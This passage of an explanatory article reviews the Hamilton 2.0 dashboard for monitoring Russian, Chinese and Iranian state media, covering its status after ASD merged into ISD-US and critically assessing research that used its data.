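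The newsletters don't show whether the dashboard kept collecting posts from these platforms after the closures. ASD's *Hamilton 2.0 Analysis*, apparently from July 2025, describes flood footage from New Mexico that the Chinese broadcaster CGTN Europe had shared on Facebook, TikTok, X and Instagram, but analysts could have found those posts on the broadcaster's public pages. Anyone using the dashboard's figures for these platforms after the closures should first check that there are posts for every week of the period.

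### The merger and the dashboard's present state

ASD's newsletter still included a Hamilton 2.0 section on 20 November 2025 (ASD, *Newsletter* archive). On 4 December, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and state disinformation, announced that ASD would leave the German Marshall Fund and merge into ISD-US on 1 January 2026 (ISD, 2025). The two organisations had already worked together on a tool for mapping Russian propaganda networks. ISD's president, Sasha Havlicek, said that the sector had been "significantly weakened" and presented the merger as a way to combine the two teams' expertise and technology.

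ASD's managing director, David Salvo, wrote in *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger* that the merger was "ASD's end as a formal initiative", though its mission would continue at ISD-US. Neither announcement includes a plan for Hamilton 2.0. According to a banner on ASD's website, the site will stay online "for the foreseeable future as a community resource and archive of our work". That wording could apply whether or not the dashboard still runs, so the fact that its page remains online is little evidence either way.

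The list of accounts, at least, remained in use. For ISD's *Hostile state responses to US action in Venezuela*, published on 27 January 2026, analysts used the list ASD had compiled for Hamilton 2.0 to collect a week of posts from X, Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. They counted 4,157 Chinese state media posts that mentioned Venezuela, or 16 per cent of the total, which implies that Chinese state media published about 26,000 posts in seven days.

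But the analysts collected the posts with Junkipedia, a separate monitoring tool. They may have preferred its search or export functions, or the dashboard may no longer have supplied what they needed. ISD wrote that Hamilton 2.0 is "now housed under ISD-US", but this could refer to either the dashboard or the list. The study therefore shows that ISD-US can still monitor these accounts in bulk, but not whether the public dashboard was receiving new posts.

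ISD (2026) has since relaunched another of ASD's tools, the Authoritarian Interference Tracker, on 29 July. It is a database of more than 290 incidents from 2022 onwards, such as cyberattacks, arson and covert political funding by Russia, China and Iran. A researcher could use it to look up an attack on a Danish water system, but not to count an embassy's posts about sanctions. ASD wrote in the FAQ for an earlier version, *Authoritarian Interference Tracker*, that the tracker did not incorporate Hamilton 2.0's data. The relaunch therefore doesn't replace the dashboard, and ISD-US does not appear to have announced a successor.

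Atlas's statement that new data arrived several times a day dates from November 2023, before CrowdTangle closed, ASD cut the display and the merger happened. A better check is to open each platform's tab and look at the date of the newest post. A post from the past few days would show that the dashboard still collects data from that platform. An empty tab or an old date would suggest that collection has stopped, though a display fault could look the same.

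## What have its makers, researchers and journalists learned from it?

ASD announced its first findings in the press releases that launched the dashboard's coverage of Russia, China and Iran. These findings combine counts that others could in principle repeat with explanations of the three governments' aims that the counts only partly support. Outside researchers later used the collected tweets, or just the list of accounts, to study their own questions.

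### How much state television covers its own country

In March 2020, ASD reported that just over 50 per cent of CGTN and CCTV's YouTube videos focused on China, while only 4 per cent of those from RT America and RT UK focused on Russia. It concluded that China was "more confident in its brand" and tried to attract viewers to China, whereas Russia tried to put them off the West. When it launched the dashboard in 2019, for example, ASD noted that RT America and RT UK had posted more than 40 segments on Jeffrey Epstein but only two on a recent nuclear accident in Russia's Arkhangelsk region, both of which criticised Western coverage of the accident.

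The gap between 50 and 4 per cent is too wide for mistakes in automated labelling to explain. But the channels had different purposes. RT America and RT UK each made programmes for one foreign country, so one would expect them to cover that country's news, while CCTV+ supplies other broadcasters with footage, much of it from China. The Chinese data also ran from November 2019 to March 2020, when the Wuhan outbreak became the world's biggest story and every broadcaster showed a lot of China.

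The Epstein figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many segments CNN or Sky News ran in the same weeks, and ASD's comparison data for global media covered only Twitter. The Arkhangelsk figure is better evidence because a Russian broadcaster would normally have an advantage in covering an accident in Russia.

### China's and Iran's diplomats join Twitter

ASD also reported in March 2020 that the number of Twitter accounts connected to Chinese embassies, consulates and ambassadors had grown more than 250 per cent since April 2019. From a base of roughly 40, that gives about 140 accounts, or about 100 if ASD meant the number had grown to two and a half times its earlier level. Researchers at Oxford University counted separately and found 39 Chinese foreign ministry diplomats on Twitter in January 2019 and more than 188 in December 2020, according to ChinaPower's *Is China Succeeding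 at Shaping Global Narratives about Covid-19?* The two starting figures are nearly the same, which makes this one of ASD's best-supported findings.

Iran had a similar expansion a year earlier. ASD found that more than 100 Iranian diplomatic accounts were opened from August to December 2018, and that eleven embassies and diplomats joined on 24 and 25 September. They are unlikely to have picked the same two days by chance, so the foreign ministry probably told them to join. ASD connected the dates with Donald Trump's speech attacking Iran at the United Nations, but Trump spoke on the 25th, so the accounts opened on the 24th cannot have been a reaction to it. The ministry may have been preparing for the General Assembly as a whole.

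Jessica Brandt and Bret Schafer, both then at ASD, analyzed the Chinese data further in Brookings' *How China's 'wolf warrior' diplomats use and abuse Twitter*. "Wolf warrior", from a nationalistic Chinese film series, is a nickname for diplomats who defend China aggressively. Brandt and Schafer wrote that China's diplomatic accounts had nearly doubled their followers, from about 1.56 million in March 2020 to 3.03 million in September, and that the more aggressive approach seemed to be "paying dividends". In a footnote, they noted that the rise came partly from at least 30 accounts added to ASD's list, some of which had existed before March but had not been identified by ASD. The total therefore overstates how fast the audience grew.

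Their figures for single accounts don't have this problem. The Chinese foreign ministry spokespeople Zhao Lijian and Hua Chunying gained 42 per cent and 121 per cent respectively, while the Kremlin's account gained 1 per cent and the Russian foreign ministry's 0.4 per cent. But those two Russian accounts tweet mainly in Russian, so they are a poor comparison for Chinese officials who address foreigners in English.

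Brandt and Schafer also showed how a record of overt accounts can lead researchers to suspicious ones. Over six months, Chinese diplomats had retweeted 566 accounts that Twitter later suspended, including nine of the 100 accounts they retweeted most. Russian diplomats had retweeted 131 such accounts in a year, none of them among their top 200. Five Chinese diplomats, including the ambassador to Venezuela, made more than 400 of the retweets of suspended accounts. Brandt and Schafer left open whether so much activity by so few people meant that they were careless about whom they shared or that someone was organising fake support.

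### Did the three states amplify one another in a circle?

The retweet rankings in ASD's own releases allow a check on the "circular amplification" it announced in 2020.

| Who retweeted | Chinese sources | Iranian sources | Russian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts (from November 2019 to March 2020) | – | Press TV third among non-Chinese news outlets | RT fourth and Sputnik fifth among non-Chinese news outlets |
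| Iranian accounts (from January 2020 to about June 2020) | Five of the 30 most retweeted non-Iranian accounts | – | One diplomat among the top 30; "little engagement" with RT and Sputnik |
| Russian accounts | No ranking in the releases | No ranking in the releases | – |

Chinese accounts retweeted Russian and Iranian outlets, and Iranian accounts retweeted Chinese ones. The link from Iran to Russia was weak, which ASD called surprising because Iranian and Russian state television told similar stories. ASD had said at the 2019 launch that Russian diplomats and media acted as "China's cheerleader" on the Hong Kong protests, the trade war and the telecoms company Huawei. RT promoted health fears about 5G networks in the West while running flattering reports from Huawei's headquarters. ASD gave no figures for this sympathetic coverage, and it doesn't show that Russian accounts retweeted Chinese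 or Iranian ones. The published evidence fits an exchange between China and Iran, with China also retweeting Russian outlets, better than it fits a circle of all three countries.

The rankings also don't show volume, so third place could mean two thousand retweets or fifty. Neither Iran nor Russia funded the two outlets ranked above Press TV, so Chinese accounts drew most heavily on other sources when they went outside their own media. A single busy account can also change the order. In the later data that Brandt and Schafer used, Chinese diplomats retweeted the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, more than any other non-Chinese account, in part because China's ambassador in Caracas tweeted so much.

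The retweets show that Chinese officials publicly passed on Russian and Iranian state material, though sometimes this was less remarkable than it sounds, as when they retweeted an RT report of another Chinese diplomat's remarks. This isn't enough to establish a joint plan. To look for one, researchers need to know at least when each account acted. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, a study that used other data, mapped interactions between 54 Russian and 329 Iranian accounts year by year. The Iranian accounts were most active at around the same time, but the study concluded only that the operations "may" have run concurrently.

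Similar messages can also have a common cause. After a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, all three governments accused the United States of hypocrisy. Each had its own reason to, since Washington had criticised how China and Iran treated protesters. ASD reported "little evidence" that any of the three had spread disinformation about the protests or tried to promote violence.

### Telegram, Facebook and Instagram in 2023

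By autumn 2023, ASD had lost its Twitter data and was comparing the countries on other platforms. In the month from 25 September, Russian state media ran the five most viewed Telegram channels on the dashboard. Chinese state media had nine of the ten most followed Facebook pages, and the ten largest Chinese pages had more than half a billion followers between them. On Instagram, the ten posts with the most likes and comments all came from Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

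ASD wrote that the three countries had "prioritized" different platforms, partly because of restrictions and bans. YouTube banned Russian and Iranian state media, and Facebook restricted some Russian outlets. Telegram blocked RT and Sputnik in the United States and Europe, but not RIA Novosti, Tass or Zvezda. Russia's strength on Telegram was therefore partly a result of other companies' restrictions. RT en Español, which no Latin American country had blocked, supports this reading. It and its programmes published eight of the ten Kremlin-affiliated Facebook posts with the most reactions.

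Bans can't explain all of the contrast, though. Even before the restrictions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian state media pages on Facebook had fewer than 100 million followers combined, so China was already ahead there. Publishing in Russian also seems to help anyone on Telegram, where China's most viewed channel and Iran's fourth most viewed belonged to their Russian-language outlets. Khamenei's ten posts reflect the popularity of one man's account and may be poor evidence of how Iran's embassies performed on Instagram.

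### The weekly analysis

In the Hamilton 2.0 section of its newsletter for 16 October 2025, ASD wrote that Russian diplomats and state media had focused on "two main narratives" that week. It reported that Russian officials had strongly denounced news that the United States might transfer Tomahawk cruise missiles to Ukraine.

ASD identified two main Russian narratives in issue after issue between January and November 2025, whatever had happened that week, because the format called for two. An analyst evidently chose the two most notable subjects, and readers can't tell whether they made up half of Russian output or a twentieth.

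One such entry, an ASD analysis from January 2025, has two Russian and two Chinese narratives, each a paragraph of examples and quotations, with no counts of posts. For a Chinese narrative about Donald Trump's return to office, it cites reports by CGTN's branches that Trump wanted to rename the Gulf of Mexico, and a report by the news agency Xinhua that he would not rule out using force to take Greenland. Newsrooms everywhere reported the same things, so we learn little about Chinese strategy from these two examples. The entry is more informative when it describes a choice about what to share. For example, Chinese consulates in New York and San Francisco shared an interview with an American professor who thought that the US and China could still avoid war.

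Earlier editions had included numbers. In its summary for 27 June to 3 July 2022, listed in *Our work on the War in Ukraine*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy reported that Russian diplomats and state media had tweeted 17,313 times, drawing 196,139 retweets and 614,738 likes. That is about 11 retweets and 36 likes per tweet, a modest response for accounts that include large broadcasters.

### The loudest tweets and the ordinary ones

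ChinaPower, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, made the most substantial outside use of the dashboard's posts. It asked whether China had changed how the world saw the pandemic. ASD supplied the data. ChinaPower's main count, which it credited to Hamilton 2.0, was more than 270,000 tweets about Covid-19 by accounts tied to the Chinese state from January 2020 to September 2021. The number peaked at about 29,400 in April 2020 and then averaged about 11,000 a month.

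ChinaPower classified the top 20 tweets from each month by subject. From January to March 2020, nearly 47 per cent praised or defended China's response. From April to June, 18 per cent did so, while 50 per cent criticised other countries. ChinaPower described this as a lasting change of approach. Over the whole period, about 43 per cent of the top tweets criticised others and 20 per cent praised or defended China.

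Twenty tweets a month for 21 months make 420, or fewer than two in every thousand of the tweets collected. They are also an unusual selection, because many were retweets of famous Americans. The most popular in January 2020 was a Chinese account's retweet of Trump praising China, and the most popular in October was a Chinese account's retweet of his announcement that he and his wife had caught the virus. If ChinaPower ranked tweets by likes or retweets, the counts for these were those of Trump's original posts, and the classification partly measures what was popular on American Twitter before an election. Chinese officials did choose to share those posts, but the percentages don't describe their output as a whole.

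The count of tweets about Fort Detrick, the American military laboratory that Chinese officials suggested as a source of the virus, is more useful because it doesn't depend on popularity. It rose from 47 in May 2021 to 402 in August, after President Biden ordered an intelligence review of the virus's origins. Even the August count was only about 4 per cent of an average month's Covid-19 output.

ChinaPower then looked at opinion polls and found no clear evidence that the campaign had worked. Across a dozen countries, the median share of people who thought China had handled the pandemic well rose from 39 to 50 per cent between 2020 and 2021, while the median share with an unfavourable view of China hardly moved from 73 per cent. The polls can't isolate the effect of tweets. Opinion might have been worse without them, and people may have rated China's handling of the pandemic more highly because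 they had watched other governments struggle.

Two publications objected more generally to how much attention researchers gave China's aggressive messages. The Diplomat's *China's Wolf Warriors Aren't the Majority of the Pack* (2022) argued that most Chinese diplomats' tweets were positive and that observers had mistaken a loud minority for the whole. The Center for European Policy Analysis likewise found that China's messages in 2020 remained mostly positive. It wrote that the "transatlantic policy and research community", to which ASD belonged, had paid more attention to Chinese disinformation than the data warranted.

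This criticism concerns how people read such data, not how ASD collected it, and it applies to some of ASD's conclusions. In its March 2020 release, ASD saw a "clear departure" from China's past behaviour partly because four of the ten Chinese state media articles with the most engagement on Facebook had criticised the Trump administration. Brandt and Schafer wrote that almost all of the tweets from Chinese embassies and representatives with the most engagement were confrontational or conspiratorial, which is compatible with The Diplomat's finding. If an embassy posts 90 polite tweets that get ten likes each and ten insults that get a thousand each, its ten most popular tweets are all insults even though 90% of its output is polite. The most popular tweets are therefore useful for studying what audiences respond to, but studying what diplomats do requires looking at all of their tweets.

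In *Leader of the Pack?*, Brazys, Dukalskis and Müller (2022) measured the tone of ordinary tweets. They took their list of accounts from the Oxford researchers rather than from ASD, and collected more than 200,000 English-language tweets, excluding retweets. They classified a random 1,000 by hand as friendly, neutral or "wolf warrior", picked out words typical of the two extremes, and used software to score every tweet by how closely its vocabulary resembled those words. They tested whether diplomats had softened after 1 June 2021, when Xinhua reported Xi Jinping's call for a more "lovable" image of China. Accounts based in OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, became friendlier than the others by 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, a small shift, and the researchers found no major change of strategy. Every tweet counted equally, so a few viral posts could not decide the result. A similar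 study could use Hamilton's archive.

To learn about covert activity, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (2020) worked with ASD to compare Hamilton 2.0 data with a suspicious Twitter network that supported the Chinese Communist Party, but it could not attribute the network to anyone. Supporters who read Chinese state media would share its themes whether or not the state controlled their accounts.

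### Borrowing the list of accounts

Some studies have used Hamilton 2.0 as a directory of state media, as ISD did for its Venezuela study in 2026. Brandt, Schafer and colleagues (2022), in *Winning the Web*, a joint report by Brookings and ASD, examined how often Chinese state media appeared among the top results of search engines. They chose their subjects partly from Hamilton data, in which #covid19 and #Xinjiang were the two hashtags that official Chinese accounts used most in 2021. They searched for 12 terms every day for 120 days on Google, Google News, Bing, Bing News and YouTube, and checked the 70,042 results against the outlets and accounts on the dashboard.

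State media accounted for 11,191 of the results, or 16 per cent. The share was 25 per cent on YouTube and Google News and 18 per cent on Bing News, but only 8 per cent on Google's ordinary search and 5 per cent on Bing's. A search for "Xinjiang" alone returned at least one state outlet in the news results on 106 days and on YouTube on 118 days.

The overall figure of 16 per cent depends heavily on the search terms. They included "Xinjiang debunked", a phrase that Chinese accounts promote and few other people would type, and "EVALI coronavirus", which refers to a conspiracy theory linking the pandemic to a vaping illness. "Uyghur", the name of the main ethnic group that China has interned in Xinjiang, produced state media in the news results on only ten days. The share would have been far lower with more terms like "Uyghur" and fewer like "Xinjiang debunked", so it can't be used to estimate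 what people usually see.

The list also missed copies of Chinese state media articles. By matching headlines exactly, Brandt and colleagues found 19 outlets in 16 countries that had republished such articles. Counting the copies would have raised the total by nearly 10 per cent. One copy, in the English-language *Helsinki Times*, appeared in web searches for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 of the 120 days. On YouTube, adding 16 influencers whom Australian researchers had linked to Beijing would have raised the number of state-affiliated videos by 27 per cent, from 3,568 to 4,522. Brandt and colleagues could not tell whether Chinese outlets deliberately targeted search engines or ranked well simply because they published so much.

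The Wall Street Journal also covered the study, in *China Excels in Google Rankings on Xinjiang and Covid-19 Searches*. Schafer favoured the simpler explanation that Chinese state media produce something about Xinjiang every day, while Western media and think tanks do not. ASD's web page about the article went further than the study, stating that Chinese sources "dominate top search results" on issues critical to Beijing. That is true of YouTube searches for "Fort Detrick", where a Chinese state channel came first on 102 of the 120 days, but 84 per cent of all the results came from other sources. GigaLaw's short digest, *Chinese-Backed Content on Political Positions Tops Search Results*, was closer to the evidence in reporting that such content "regularly appears among top results".

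In January 2025, ASD noted that StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, had mentioned the dashboard in its recommendations on fact-checking with AI. The dashboard suits that work because a fact-checker's first task is often to find out whether a state outlet published a particular claim.
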